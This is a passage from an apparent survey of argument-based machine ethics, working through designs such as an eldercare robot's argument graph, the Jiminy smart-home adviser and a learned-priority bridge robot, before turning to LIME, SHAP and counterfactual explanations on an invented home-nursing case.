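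In S1 these rules produce ten arguments:

| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| X1 | charging is acceptable | charge |
| X2 | warning is acceptable | warn |
| X3 | notifying is acceptable | notify |
| X4 | seeking a task is acceptable | seek task |
| X5 | u7; warning is acceptable | charging is not acceptable |
| X6 | u7; notifying is acceptable | charging is not acceptable |
| X7 | u4; seeking a task is acceptable | charging is not acceptable |
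| X8 | u5; warning is acceptable | notifying is not acceptable |
| X9 | u7; warning is acceptable | seeking a task is not acceptable |
| X10 | u7; notifying is acceptable | seeking a task is not acceptable |

An argument's conclusion determines which arguments it attacks. X5, X6 and X7 attack X1. X8 attacks every argument that assumes notifying is acceptable, namely X3, X6 and X10. X9 and X10 attack the two arguments that assume seeking a task is acceptable, X4 and X7. No argument concludes that warning is unacceptable, so nothing attacks X2, X5, X8 or X9.

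The grounded extension takes one step to find. As before, F(S) is the set of arguments that S defends. F(∅) = {X2, X5, X8, X9}, because nothing attacks these four arguments. Applying F again adds nothing, because each of the other six arguments is attacked by at least one of these four. X2 is the only accepted argument whose conclusion is an action, so the robot should warn. The attacks contain no loops, so the preferred extension is the same set.

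The graph shows why the robot chose to warn rather than charge. No argument attacks the assumption that the consequences of warning are acceptable, whereas X5 attacks charging and both premises of X5 stand. Liao and colleagues explain the choice in terms of duties, saying that some reduction in harm, even with some loss of autonomy, is preferable to some gain in readiness. Good to the patient does not affect the choice because warning and charging score the same on it.

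A patient's family would want to know that charging scores −1 on harm, which is worse than just failing to reduce it, but this wording leaves that out. The gap on harm is therefore two points, twice what u7 requires.

The reason for the warning also depends on the alternative it is compared with. Harm is the reason for choosing it over charging or seeking a task. Warning and notifying the overseer have the same score on harm, so the reason for choosing between them is autonomy. A daughter who asks "Why didn't it call me?" should therefore get a different answer from one who asks "Why didn't it leave him alone?", and the graph contains both answers.

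To keep the model simple, Liao and colleagues let arguments attack only the assumptions about actions, not the clauses. Someone who thinks that u7 gives autonomy too little weight therefore cannot add that objection to the graph.

### Rerunning the record

Anyone with the score table and the clauses can verify the ten arguments. Four actions have action rules, which makes twelve ordered pairs, and testing each pair against ten clauses takes 120 checks. Nine of these checks succeed, but the preprint by Liao and colleagues lists principle rules for only six of those nine.

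The three missing arguments follow from the model's own definitions. Clause u10 also favours warning over charging, since the differences (0, −1, 2, 0, 0, −1, 0) all meet its minimums (−1, −4, 1, −1, −4, −4, −1), and it favours notifying over charging. Clause u3 favours warning over notifying, because they differ only by the one-point advantage on autonomy that u3 requires. The complete graph therefore has thirteen arguments.

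The extra arguments don't change the chosen action, but they do change the prediction you would make from the record if someone revised the principle. Suppose an engineer deletes u5. In the shorter graph of ten arguments, X8 disappears and nothing attacks the argument for notifying, so both warning and notifying are accepted. The robot would still warn, because of u3, so anyone who used the shorter graph to predict the effect of the deletion would get it wrong.

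The omission of u3 also affects the explanation. Clause u5 favours an action that is no worse on any duty, apart from a possible one-point shortfall on readiness. It would favour an action over an identical one, so it can only show that warning is at least as good as notifying. Clause u3 requires better treatment of the patient's autonomy, the consideration most people would cite.

A checker can also change the scores, for example by lowering warning's score on harm from 1 to 0 on the theory that a warning alone won't get the medicine taken. Subtracting warning's scores from notifying's now gives (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, −1, 0), and both u7 and u10 favour notifying. Warning no longer satisfies any duty, so it doesn't get an action rule. Notifying still beats charging and seeking a task, so the one-point change reverses the decision and makes notifying the only accepted action.

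Autonomy cannot change the result back, because u7 sets no effective minimum on autonomy. A one-point advantage on harm would be enough for notifying to beat warning, even if warning fully respected autonomy.

Other changes have less effect. If warning scored −2 on autonomy instead of −1, it would have the same scores as notifying on every duty. Clause u5 would then favour each over the other, and the arguments would allow either. Raising charging's score on readiness from 1 to 2, the top of the scale, would not change which action wins.

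Liao and colleagues describe a situation, S2, in which readiness does go up. This is the case of the contradictory battery readings, where the robot also knows that the battery is behaving abnormally. The low reading counts against the full one, but the full reading would count against the low one only if the battery were behaving normally. The robot therefore accepts that the battery is low. Charging now scores 2 on readiness, while reminding and engaging score −2. The other rows of the score table stay the same.

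In S2, charging minus seeking a task is (0, 3, 0, −2, 0, 0, 0), which exactly meets the minimums of u9. The reverse difference, (0, −3, 0, 2, 0, 0, 0), satisfies u4, so the two actions attack each other. The preprint leaves this out because it carries the rules over unchanged from S1, where the gap on readiness was only two points, too small for u9.

Warning still wins in S2. It defeats charging under u7 and u10 and seeking a task under u7, so the conflict between charging and seeking a task affects only which comes second. But if the robot's speaker and network connection failed, it could neither warn nor notify. The rules carried over from S1 would then make it seek a task despite its low battery. The complete set of rules would give a tie, and the record would need to include whatever broke the tie.

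### Do the arguments match the robot?

The robot sorts a list and never consults this graph, so the graph is faithful only if the two procedures always give the same result, which has to be proved. It doesn't matter when the graph is drawn, because the model generates its rules from the score table and the clauses, and the same inputs would produce the same graph a year later.

Liao and colleagues prove that an action can come first exactly when some acceptable set of arguments contains the action's argument. They prove each direction of this claim separately. A set is acceptable if no member attacks another member or itself, and the set defends all its members.

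Suppose an action can come first. Any argument against it must rest on a clause that favours some rival. But since the action can come first, some clause also favours it over that rival, and this clause provides a counterattack. The argument for the action and all such counterattacks together form a set that defends itself.

For the converse, suppose the argument for an action belongs to a set that defends itself. Liao and colleagues reason that if a rival were strictly preferable to the action, the rival's attack would keep the action's argument out of the set. No rival can therefore be strictly preferable, so the action can come first.

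They also prove that if only one action can come first, the framework has a single *complete extension*, a set without internal attacks that contains exactly the arguments it defends. This set is the grounded extension, which in S1 is {X2, X5, X8, X9}.

The second half of the main proof has a gap unless the preferences are transitive, meaning that if one action beats a second, it also beats everything the second beats. An attacked argument can still be accepted if something else defeats the attacker. So if a rival defeats the original action, and a third action defeats the rival but not the original, the original action's argument is accepted again. Anderson and Anderson say that a principle can define a transitive relation, but the ten clauses don't guarantee one.

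Changing one number in the S1 table is enough to show this. Let warning score −2 on good instead of −1, which the model's scale permits:

1. Warning still beats notifying, though only under u3, the clause missing from the published record. The difference is (0, 0, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0), which no longer satisfies u5.
2. Notifying still beats seeking a task, under u7.
3. Warning no longer beats seeking a task. It is three points worse on good, and every clause allows a shortfall of at most two. Seeking a task doesn't beat warning either, because it is two points worse on harm.

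If the actions are sorted so that each is preferable to the next, warning must come first. One such order is warn, notify, seek task, charge, engage, remind. The grounded extension, however, contains both the argument for warning and the argument for seeking a task, even though the robot cannot do both. This is because the only attack on seeking a task comes from notifying, which warning defeats.

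None of the published score tables has a −2 on good, so the robot may never be in this position. S1 and S2 avoid the problem because warning beats each of the other five actions directly and nothing beats warning. However, the proof doesn't cover every table of scores that the model allows. For a full guarantee, someone would have to show that the decision tree produces only tables with transitive preferences, or the software could test each table before it stores the arguments, which would take little computation with six actions.

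### Where the scores and clauses come from

The most important number in S1 is the harm score of 1 for warning the patient, because without it the robot would have notified the overseer. None of the ten arguments explains that score, which implies that warning this patient reduces harm as much as telling someone who could come and help. This may be reasonable if patients usually give in when the robot warns them, but a checker would want evidence that they do.

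A scenario from the healthcare paper by Anderson and Anderson shows how many considerations can go into a score. A robot called ETHEL reminds a resident to take a medicine meant to make him more comfortable. He is busy talking and says he will take it later. ETHEL accepts this because his autonomy outweighs a small benefit. By the time of the second reminder, a doctor has indicated that the resident will soon be in much pain without the medicine. He ignores ETHEL again, and this time it tells a nurse.

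The decision depended on the doctor's information, but a record like the one for S1 would show that information only as a changed number in the harm column. Someone who suspected that the doctor had confused two patients could not use the record to check.

The record omits uncertainty in the same way. Anderson and Anderson regard time and probability as "meta-features", which affect the scores but do not belong in the principle. The part of the system that supplies the scores has to account for them. This keeps the clauses simple, but a reader of the record cannot tell whether a score of −1 on harm means a mild harm that is nearly certain or a worse one that is unlikely.

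GenEth links each clause to the cases that satisfy it, and Anderson and Anderson propose using those cases and their origins to justify a system's actions. The arguments for S1 include only the clauses, such as u7. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that they have not represented the relation between the principle and its cases, and leave it to future work.

The cases matter because GenEth starts with the lowest possible minimums and raises them only when a negative case forces it to. The −4 for autonomy in u7 could therefore mean that ethicists considered severe intrusions and judged them acceptable for a small reduction in harm, or that GenEth never received such a case. In the driving example, the rule that GenEth learned from the lane change placed no limit on how badly the car could do at staying in lane, but only because its cases did not yet include the driver who drifted.

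Anderson and Anderson tested some of GenEth's principles against the judgments of ethicists. Five ethicists answered 28 questions in four domains (medication reminding, treatment reconsideration, search and rescue, and assisted driving), and 123 of their 140 answers (88%) matched the program's. A majority of the ethicists never disagreed with the program on any question. One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed every time. Without that person's answers, the match is 95 out of 112, or 85%. Also, 60% of the questions came from cases that GenEth had trained on, which makes agreement easier. These are decent results for the learning method, but the test did not cover the ten eldercare clauses.

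Someone who doubts u7 can ask the ethicists about a new case, in which one action reduces harm by one point more than its rival but does as badly as possible on autonomy. If the ethicists prefer the rival, GenEth would have to raise one of the minimums in u7, and perhaps add a clause. If the ethicists are split, Anderson and Anderson would not let the robot decide, since they hold that machines should not make decisions on which ethicists genuinely disagree. They also suggest that a clause might carry a measure of certainty, based on the size of the majority behind its cases. With such a figure beside u7, the patient's daughter could see whether the experts were nearly unanimous about overriding her father's wishes or only narrowly in favour.

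## How do argument-based systems handle conflicting values, several stakeholders and uncertainty?

The eldercare robot treats its perceptions as certain and ranks its actions by a single principle, which stays fixed once the robot is in use. Five other designs each lack at least one of these features.

### Deciding without knowing the facts

When a patient calls, the hospital robot that Baum and colleagues describe must either answer or recharge. It can only estimate what the caller needs, because patients who could set a priority might mark everything as urgent. A common way to choose under such uncertainty is to maximise expected utility:

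EU(φ | θ) = Σ_ω Outcome(θ, φ, ω) × U(ω)

Here φ is an option, θ is the information the robot has and ω is a state of the world that might result. Outcome(θ, φ, ω) is the probability of that state if the robot takes the option, U(ω) is the state's value, and the sum covers every possible state.

Suppose the robot is beside a patient who needs resuscitation, and it has enough power to resuscitate them but not to get back to the charger afterwards. With invented numbers, let a saved life be worth 10 and a dead battery −1. Staying is then worth 10 − 1 = 9. If the robot leaves to recharge, it has a 60% chance of saving two other patients later, which is worth 0.6 × 20 = 12, so it leaves. Raising the value of a life to 100 doesn't make the robot stay, because staying is then worth 99 and leaving is worth 120.

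The ranked principles are meant to prevent this. Each principle specifies which options are permitted in a given situation, and if several principles apply, the highest-ranked one takes precedence. The hospital robot must answer a high-priority call. It must recharge if the call is low-priority and the battery won't cover both the task and the trip to the charger. Otherwise it may do either. A robot that knew what the caller needed could rule out the forbidden options before computing any utilities, so it would stay with the dying patient even if leaving had a higher utility.

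Since the robot doesn't know, the design builds arguments in three layers:

1. For each thing the call might be about, and each principle that would then apply, the robot constructs an argument for the options that the principle permits. The argument's strength is the probability of the case multiplied by the weight of the principle. Higher-ranked principles have larger weights.
2. For each option, the robot adds up the strengths of the arguments that permit it.
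3. The robot adds the option's expected utility to this sum and takes the option with the highest total. It breaks ties at random.

Suppose the battery is low, and the call has a 10% chance of being for a resuscitation and a 90% chance of being for a glass of water. If the rescue principle has a weight of 50 and the battery principle a weight of 5, answering scores 0.1 × 50 = 5 and recharging scores 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. Adding expected utilities of 1 for answering and 2 for recharging gives totals of 6 and 6.5, so the robot recharges. If the rescue principle had a weight of 60, answering would total 7 and the robot would answer. The rescue principle outranks the battery principle in both cases, so the ranking alone does not determine the choice.

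Baum and colleagues accept that nobody could guarantee that this robot will attempt a rescue whenever there is the smallest hope. They say that its behaviour would still always be justifiable, and that designers of autonomous weapons should keep the strict filter. But the last step adds moral strength to expected utility as if they were measured in the same unit. In their example, an option with a moral strength of 18 and a utility of 3 beats one with 10 and 10, by 21 to 20. Doubling every utility changes the totals to 24 and 30 and reverses the choice, although it would make no difference to an ordinary expected-utility maximiser. They say that they have not finally settled on addition.

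The robot stores the arguments that produced its decision so that someone can consult them later. If the decision instead comes from a black box, for instance because the robot learned its instrumental decision-making from data, someone could still reconstruct arguments afterwards. Baum and colleagues worry that these might be post hoc rationalisations that miss the true reasons. They leave the problem open but suggest starting by deriving predictions from the arguments and looking for cases where the predictions fail. The problem could affect more of their design than they say, because expected utility enters the final argument only as a number. If a neural network supplied that number, part of the record would be opaque even though the arguments still determined the action.

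Nobody has tested the framework beyond its toy example, and the paper does not explain how to turn the stored graph into an explanation for a patient. The graph could also get very large. With three waiting calls and four possible tasks behind each, the robot would already have to consider 64 cases.

### Judging a choice by how it might turn out

*Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2023) implements a procedure by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson as a program. For each way an action could turn out, the program checks whether the choice would still be defensible in retrospect. A choice can be defensible even if it turns out badly. For example, someone who turns down an apple for a coin toss that could win them a holiday can lose the toss and still say it was a good bet.

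The program generates its arguments from an *argumentation scheme*, a common pattern of argument that comes with standard questions, called *critical questions*, to test it. In this scheme, each argument claims that it was acceptable to perform a certain action, which led to a certain outcome with a certain probability. The first critical question is whether this outcome violated a moral principle that an outcome of the other action did not. The second is whether the chosen action was more likely than the other action to violate that principle. If both answers are yes, the argument from the other outcome attacks this one. For a utilitarian principle, the program instead asks whether the other outcome was better and whether the other action had the higher expected utility.

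In the test case, a student starts revising the night before an exam. The university's automated library has loan records showing that all the other students have borrowed the same book. It can either use their data to recommend the book or make no recommendation.

If the library recommends the book, the student has a 60% chance of using it. The chance of passing is 70% with the book and 30% without it. There is also a 5% chance that the other students find out about their data. A recommendation therefore has eight possible outcomes. The most likely is that the student uses the book and passes and nobody finds out, with a probability of 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.399. If the library keeps quiet, the student either passes (30%) or fails (70%).

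Suppose only passing matters and is worth 1. The expected utility of recommending the book is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54, against 0.3 for keeping quiet. In four outcomes, the library recommends the book and the student passes. Each is better than the outcome in which the library keeps quiet and the student fails, and recommending also has the higher expected utility, so the arguments based on those four outcomes attack the argument based on this one. If the library recommends the book and the student fails anyway, the argument for recommending still has a defence, because recommending had the higher expected utility. Nothing successfully attacks any of the eight arguments for recommending, so the library recommends the book.

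Kolker and colleagues ran the program on this case under five sets of moral considerations. The expected utilities below follow from their probabilities:

| What matters | Recommend | Keep quiet | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing is worth 1 | 0.54 | 0.30 | recommend |
| As above, and discovery by the other students costs 1 | 0.49 | 0.30 | recommend |
| As above, but discovery costs 5 | 0.29 | 0.30 | keep quiet |
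| Discovery matters immeasurably more than passing | worse on discovery | better on discovery | keep quiet |
| Passing is worth 1, and a rule forbids misusing data | 0.54, but breaks the rule | 0.30 | keep quiet |

The first three rows give the same choices as maximising expected utility because, with a single scale of utility, an attack succeeds only if the attacking action has at least as high an expected utility as the action it attacks. No attack can therefore defeat an argument for the action with the highest expected utility. Every other action has at least one outcome worse than the best outcome of the leading action, so at least one argument for it is always defeated. The arguments defend the choice in a way people can follow, but they do not change it.

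They also inherit its sensitivity to exact numbers. The decision flips when the cost of discovery reaches 4.8 times the value of passing, and it would be hard to justify choosing 4.7 over 4.9. For such cases, Kolker and colleagues offer utility classes, where any loss in a higher class outweighs every gain in a lower one. They acknowledge that a remote chance of something in the higher class then outweighs a near certainty in the lower one.

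In the last row, the procedure does something that expected utility cannot. Recommending always breaks the data rule, so the arguments for keeping quiet attack all eight arguments for recommending. The utilitarian attacks on outcomes where keeping quiet ends in failure also remain. No action is fully acceptable, so the program adds up the probabilities of each action's surviving outcomes. Recommending scores 0 and keeping quiet scores 0.3. The published pseudocode instead registers neither attack when two theories attack in opposite directions, which would give keeping quiet a score of 1. The choice is the same, but anyone rerunning the record would need to know which version the library used.

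The software is public, and all its tests use this one invented case. Kolker and colleagues supplied the possible outcomes by hand. A working system would have to find them itself, and it could not justify its choice against an outcome it had missed.

### Reaching agreement between stakeholders

So far a single party has supplied all the principles. Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2019), in *Building Jiminy Cricket*, propose a moral adviser inside a machine, where software representatives of the manufacturer, the law and the users each contribute norms. In their example, a smart home detects that a teenager is smoking marijuana, which is illegal there. The house can do nothing, tell the parents, or tell the police as well. Each norm promotes certain values, and the norms and observations produce five arguments:

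- **A (family):** Do not call the police. Smoking marijuana is bad behaviour, parents should hear about bad behaviour, and once they know, the police should stay out of it. *Values: health, responsibility, autonomy.*
- **B (law):** Call the police. A minor who smokes marijuana is breaking the law, and the police should hear about illegal behaviour. *Values: health, legality.*
- **C (manufacturer):** Do not call the police. The company should do good to its customers, so it should not report them unless the law requires it. *Values: good to customers, privacy.*
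- **D (child):** If the marijuana is medicinal, smoking it does not count as illegal behaviour.
- **E (observation):** The marijuana is recreational.

B attacks A and C, and both attack B. D also attacks B, and E attacks D. The grounded extension is just {E}, which establishes that the smoking is recreational but does not settle whether to call the police. There are two preferred extensions, {B, E} for calling the police and {A, C, E} for not calling them.

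To choose between them, the adviser ranks the values. In the example, the order is legality, responsibility, privacy, autonomy, good to customers, health. The adviser also needs a rule for comparing sets of values, and Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre consider two. Under the *democratic* rule, a set is at least as good as another if it has, for every value in the other set, a value that ranks at least as high. Under the *elitist* rule, it is at least as good if all its values rank at least as high as some single value in the other set.

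Because the six values are ranked in a single order, the democratic rule only has to compare the highest value in each set, and the elitist rule the lowest. The highest values are legality for {B, E} and responsibility for {A, C, E}, so under the democratic rule the house calls the police. Health is the lowest value in both sets, so the elitist rule produces a tie.

The name "democratic" is misleading here. The family and the manufacturer both oppose the call, and their side promotes five values while the other side promotes two, but neither fact affects the result. Because legality ranks highest, a position that promotes it will always beat one that doesn't. Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre say they do not want a system that always puts the law above the manufacturer's image, but this ranking comes close to doing so.

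The decision to involve the police also depends on whether the house's sensors can distinguish medicinal from recreational smoking, which they may be bad at. Without E, the argument that relies on this distinction, nothing attacks D, D defeats B, and the grounded extension becomes {A, C, D}. The house then doesn't involve the police, and nobody has to rank any values.

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes Jiminy as working in three steps. It first checks whether the attacks among the arguments already resolve the dilemma. If not, it combines the stakeholders' norms to see whether their joint expertise resolves it. If that also fails, it uses context-dependent rules to decide which stakeholder takes precedence. The smart home example suggests how the second step could help. The manufacturer's norm has an exception for legally required reports, and under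 the law's own norms this is such a report. Combining these norms removes the manufacturer's objection, so only the family and the law still disagree.

Jiminy's arguments are meant to determine what the machine does. The 2019 paper works through the smart home example by hand and reports no software. It assumes that someone can build representatives that construct new arguments for each situation from documents written by companies and users. It calls the form of those documents an open problem. It also mentions that a user who enters norms last, after seeing everyone else's, could tailor them to win, which would be unfair to the other stakeholders.

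### Weighing facts instead of principles

A designer who doesn't want to rank values can try to base decisions on the facts of the case instead. *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions* (Baldi, D'Asaro and colleagues, 2025) starts from assumption-based argumentation, as the reconstruction of the eldercare robot did. The assumptions are ethical principles, and only facts have weights of their own.

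In their example, another patient refuses medicine, and a care robot can either give it or withhold it. The assumption "act beneficently", together with the risk to the patient's health, supports giving the medicine. The assumption "respect autonomy", together with the refusal, supports withholding it. Each course of action attacks the other's principle. Without weights, there are two acceptable positions, one for each principle, and no basis for choosing between them.

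Baldi and colleagues then give the health risk a weight of 7 and the refusal a weight of 9, because the patient is very reluctant. An argument is as strong as the weakest fact it uses. The attacks on autonomy and beneficence each use both facts, so each has a strength of 7.

The user can set an *inconsistency budget*, the maximum strength of attack that they are willing to disregard. With a budget of 7, the user can disregard both attacks, which allows a third position that accepts both principles. This position supports giving the medicine with a strength of 7 and not giving it with a strength of 9. Baldi and colleagues read this as a slight recommendation not to give it. The budget limits the strength of each disregarded attack but not their total, so disregarding ten attacks of strength 7 needs no larger budget than disregarding one.

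The method doesn't openly rank the principles, but comparing a refusal of 9 with a risk of 7 assumes that a point of reluctance matters as much as a point of danger, which in effect gives autonomy and beneficence equal weight. A clinician might also object to how the method treats the patient's reduced mental capacity. Reduced capacity can raise the estimate of risk, but it doesn't lower the weight of the refusal, even though doubts about capacity are usually doubts about whether a refusal should count.

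The recommendation also depends on an assumed risk figure. Baldi and colleagues use a risk of 0.7 for a patient whose condition scores 0.9 for severity and 0.8 for reduced mental capacity. Earlier in the paper, they cite a system that rated the risk at 95% for a patient with the same two scores. With that figure, giving the medicine would have the stronger support and the recommendation would reverse.

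This is the only design of the five that leaves the action to a person. Baldi and colleagues want it to help a human operator sort out ethical conflicts, and the operator can override its recommendation. They have published a working program and applied it to this scenario, but have not tried it with clinicians or patients.

### Learning priorities from corrections

Dargasz simulated a delivery robot that must rescue swimmers and avoid pushing pedestrians off a narrow bridge. The robot starts with no rules or ranking and learns its priorities from a moral judge's corrections to individual decisions. If two unranked duties conflict, it picks one at random. When the judge points out a neglected duty, the robot adds a rule for it if one is missing and ranks that rule above the ones it had just followed.

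The duties then restrict what the robot may do in one of two ways. If the robot has a duty to achieve something, such as a rescue, a neural network trained for that task takes control. If it has a duty to avoid something, such as pushing people, a filter called a *shield* blocks forbidden moves while the robot continues its delivery.

The main experiment used a seven-by-seven grid. Dargasz trained the delivery and rescue networks for 3,000 episodes each and the network behind the shield on 30,000 random positions. The judge, a program that put rescue first, then corrected the robot for 100 episodes. In 1,000 test episodes, the robot always delivered the package, and it carried out a rescue in all 631 episodes in which someone fell in. It also pushed someone off the bridge 44 times, the same as the number of conflicts it detected.

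For comparison, Dargasz trained another agent on a single reward that combined the delivery with both duties. That agent also made every delivery and every rescue, and it pushed nobody. It had learned to wait a moment for the bridge to clear and still reach the swimmer in time.

Dargasz replies that the second agent was exploiting a quirk of the simulation, since a real robot would not know how long a swimmer has left. The agent had also learned where the person would fall in, and it went there to wait. This is a reasonable defence of the ranking, but the ranking is not the only cause of the 44 pushes. The robot counts two duties as conflicting if no single next move satisfies both, and its rescue network allows only the next step on the route it has learned to treat as fastest. Waiting for one step therefore counts as failing to rescue. Someone reading a record of such a decision would read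 that the robot could not fulfil both duties, although the other agent did.

The reasons also leave out probabilities. Dargasz repeatedly started the robot in the dilemma, with a 50% chance that a collision would push the person off the bridge. When the swimmer had a 10% chance of drowning at each step, the robot completed a rescue in 761 of 1,000 episodes and pushed someone off the bridge in 456. At 30%, it still rushed across the bridge, although it pushed someone off more often (450 times) than it completed a rescue (413). Dargasz thinks the ranking was still sound for a judge who didn't know the odds, but accepts that a judge should take real drowning statistics into account.

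Other tests showed that the robot could have the right reasons and still act wrongly. In one, Dargasz changed only the spot where people fall in. The robot still recognised its duty to rescue them, but it kept heading for the old spot and made only 99 rescues in the 396 episodes in which someone fell in. In another, Dargasz moved a stationary person from one bridge to the other. The shield did not recognise the new danger, and the robot pushed the person in 438 times in 1,000 episodes without detecting any conflict. An auditor who read only the robot's reasons would have found the right duties in force, even though the robot was breaking them. Retraining the networks fixed both problems.

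The judge cannot correct this kind of error, because feedback changes only the robot's rules and their order. If the robot already has the right rule in the right place, it disregards the objection.

Dargasz also tried a larger grid with three bridges and four moving people. The robot again made every delivery. Someone was in the water in 577 episodes, and the robot earned the reward for a rescue 568 times. It pushed people only in the 40 conflicts it detected. The comparison method never reached training because calculating its reward took longer than the two-hour limit.

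### Who sets the priorities?

In all five designs, people make moral choices before the system makes any:

| Design | What settles a conflict | What the arguments control | What people must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital robot | the highest sum of moral strength and expected utility | the action | principles, their weights, utilities |
| Jiminy | attacks between arguments, then a ranking of values | the action | each party's norms, the ranking, the rule for comparing sets |
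| Hypothetical retrospection | the most probability left after attacks | the action | utilities, forbidden outcomes, possible futures |
| Weighted arguments | the strength of the facts behind each action | a recommendation | rules, scales for the facts, the budget |
| Bridge robot | a learned ranking of duties | which network or filter is in charge | a moral judge, the training rewards |

Anyone who rejects those choices has little reason to accept what follows from them. Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre expect that certification authorities will supply rankings when they approve a system for sale, and that users could choose their own where little can go wrong. They also suggest that stakeholders might argue about the ranking in another layer of argumentation. That could narrow the disagreement, but the new layer could also end in a tie and would then need its own tie-breaking rule.

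Dargasz considers who should act as the moral judge and points to research on voting and public deliberation. Relying on public opinion alone would make the robot's morality depend on what happens to be popular, so Dargasz suggests including ethicists and starting the robot with some reasons that many moral theories support. This seems sensible for the duty to rescue, but it helps less with ranking rescue over not pushing, because the theories disagree about that ranking.

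The usual reply to the objection is that every system that makes moral choices has priorities, and a record of arguments at least makes them visible. In the smart home example, a parent who is angry that the house involved the police can see that the decision depended on ranking legality above responsibility. The parent can swap the two, rerun the comparison and find that the house would not have involved the police. This identifies what the parent and the legislator disagree about, though it doesn't show that the parent is right.

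The agent that Dargasz used for comparison lacks this. Its method calculates the weight that moral rewards need, relative to the delivery, for the duties to come first. That weight was 1.95 when people fell in from the shore and 2.2 when they fell from the bridge. Because it changes with the location of the hazard, the weight is hard to read as a moral judgment, and a critic could not easily say what a better one would be.

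Even argument-based designs can hide some of the most important choices, because these do not look like moral choices. When legality is ranked first, the system calls the police under the democratic rule but not under the elitist one. The hospital robot's choice can depend on the unit used to measure utility. The bridge robot pushes people partly because someone defined a rescue as taking the fastest route. A record that listed only the principles and their ranking would omit the rule, the unit and the definition.

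Another problem with a learned ranking is that the people who teach it may disagree. Suppose one member of a panel tells the bridge robot to rank rescue above not pushing, and another later tells it the opposite. The published procedure adds rankings and never removes any, so the robot would rank each duty above the other. Under Dargasz's definitions, each duty would then defeat the other whenever they conflicted. The robot would conclude that it had neither duty and carry on delivering its package.

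## How are post hoc explanations made, and how can they misstate a decision?

In the argument-based designs, people can at least read the principles and priorities. Many decisions about loans, treatment and parole instead come from a *black box*, a model that is too complicated for anyone to follow or that its owner keeps secret. People can still explain such a decision afterwards by changing the input and seeing how the output changes. LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations all work this way, and one small case is enough to compare them.

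The case and all its numbers are invented. A hospital has a few places in a home-nursing programme. A model scores each applicant, and anyone with 50 points or more gets a place:

score = need − 14 × (over 80) − 24 × (lives alone) × (missed an appointment)

Each bracket is 1 if the description fits the patient and 0 if it doesn't. Neither living alone nor missing an appointment lowers the score by itself, but together they lower it by 24 points. An 84-year-old woman has 70 points for medical need, lives alone and has missed an appointment. Her score is 70 − 14 − 24 = 32, so she doesn't get a place. The explanation methods have access only to the scores, not the formula. For brevity, they will treat her medical need as fixed.

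### LIME: a simple model fitted around one decision

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) relies on the idea that a complicated model may behave simply in the neighbourhood of a single case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, define the explanation of a case x as

ξ(x) = argmin_{g ∈ G} [ L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g) ]

Here f is the black box, g is a candidate from a family G of simple models, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. L measures how badly g imitates f near x:

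L(f, g, π_x) = Σ π_x(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

The sum covers altered copies z of the case, and z′ lists which facts each copy keeps. The weight π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) shrinks as the distance D from the original case x grows, and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood.

In practice, LIME makes random copies of the case with some facts switched off, runs the black box on each copy, and fits a weighted linear model to the results. The patient has only three facts to switch, which makes eight copies, so we can use them all. If each switched fact cuts a copy's weight to a third, the best fit is

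83.5 − 14 × (over 80) − 18 × (lives alone) − 18 × (missed an appointment)

For the patient, this gives 33.5, close to the true 32. LIME therefore reports living alone and the missed appointment as the main factors, at 18 points each, followed by age at 14.

### SHAP: dividing the score among the features

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrowed a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. In SHAP, the players are the features, and feature i receives its *Shapley value*:

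φ_i = Σ_{S ⊆ F∖{i}} [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

F is the set of all features, and f(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in S are known. The formula is equivalent to adding the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the change in expected output when feature i is added.

SHAP normally fills in unknown features by averaging over data. For simplicity, this example takes them from one reference patient, who has the same medical need, is under 80, lives with family and has missed no appointments. This patient scores 70. Adding "over 80" lowers the score by 14, whatever order the features are added in. Adding the missed appointment lowers it by 24 if "lives alone" has already been added, and otherwise doesn't change it. "Lives alone" comes first in half the orders, so SHAP attributes a 12-point drop to the missed appointment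 and another 12-point drop to living alone.

The three values add up to 38, the difference between 70 and 32. Lundberg and Lee call this property *local accuracy*. They prove that Shapley values are the only additive attributions that have both this property and two others: a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's share never falls when its contribution to the model stays the same or grows.

### Counterfactuals: the smallest change that alters the outcome

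A counterfactual explanation describes how the facts would have to differ for the decision to change. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, describe it as the standard approach in machine learning for helping people understand decisions about them. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, find the altered case x′ by solving

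argmin_{x′} max_λ [ λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′) ]

The first term moves the output towards the desired result y′, and raising λ strengthens this effect. The second term keeps x′ close to the real case. Wachter and colleagues suggest measuring the distance between them by adding up the changes to all the features, each divided by that feature's typical spread in the data.

For the patient, let the target be any score of at least 50 and the distance be the number of facts changed. Two answers tie for closest because each changes only one fact. She would have scored 56 and got a place if she had missed no appointments, or if she had not lived alone.

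The choice of distance can greatly change the explanation. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam scores and race. One student had a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. Under plain squared distance, this student would have needed a grade average of 8.4, far off the scale, to reach an average prediction. Under the recommended distance, the grade average stayed at 2.7 and the exam score rose to 34.9.

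The three methods give the patient these accounts:

| Method | Over 80 | Lives alone | Missed an appointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | −14 | −18 | −18 |
| SHAP | −14 | −12 | −12 |
| Counterfactuals | not mentioned | a place if she didn't | a place if she hadn't |

None of them explains why a missed appointment should count against someone who lives alone. The patient may have missed it because nobody could drive her to the clinic, which would be a reason to send a nurse to her home. The table would be the same whether the hospital had a good reason for the rule, a bad reason or no reason.

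### Poor approximations

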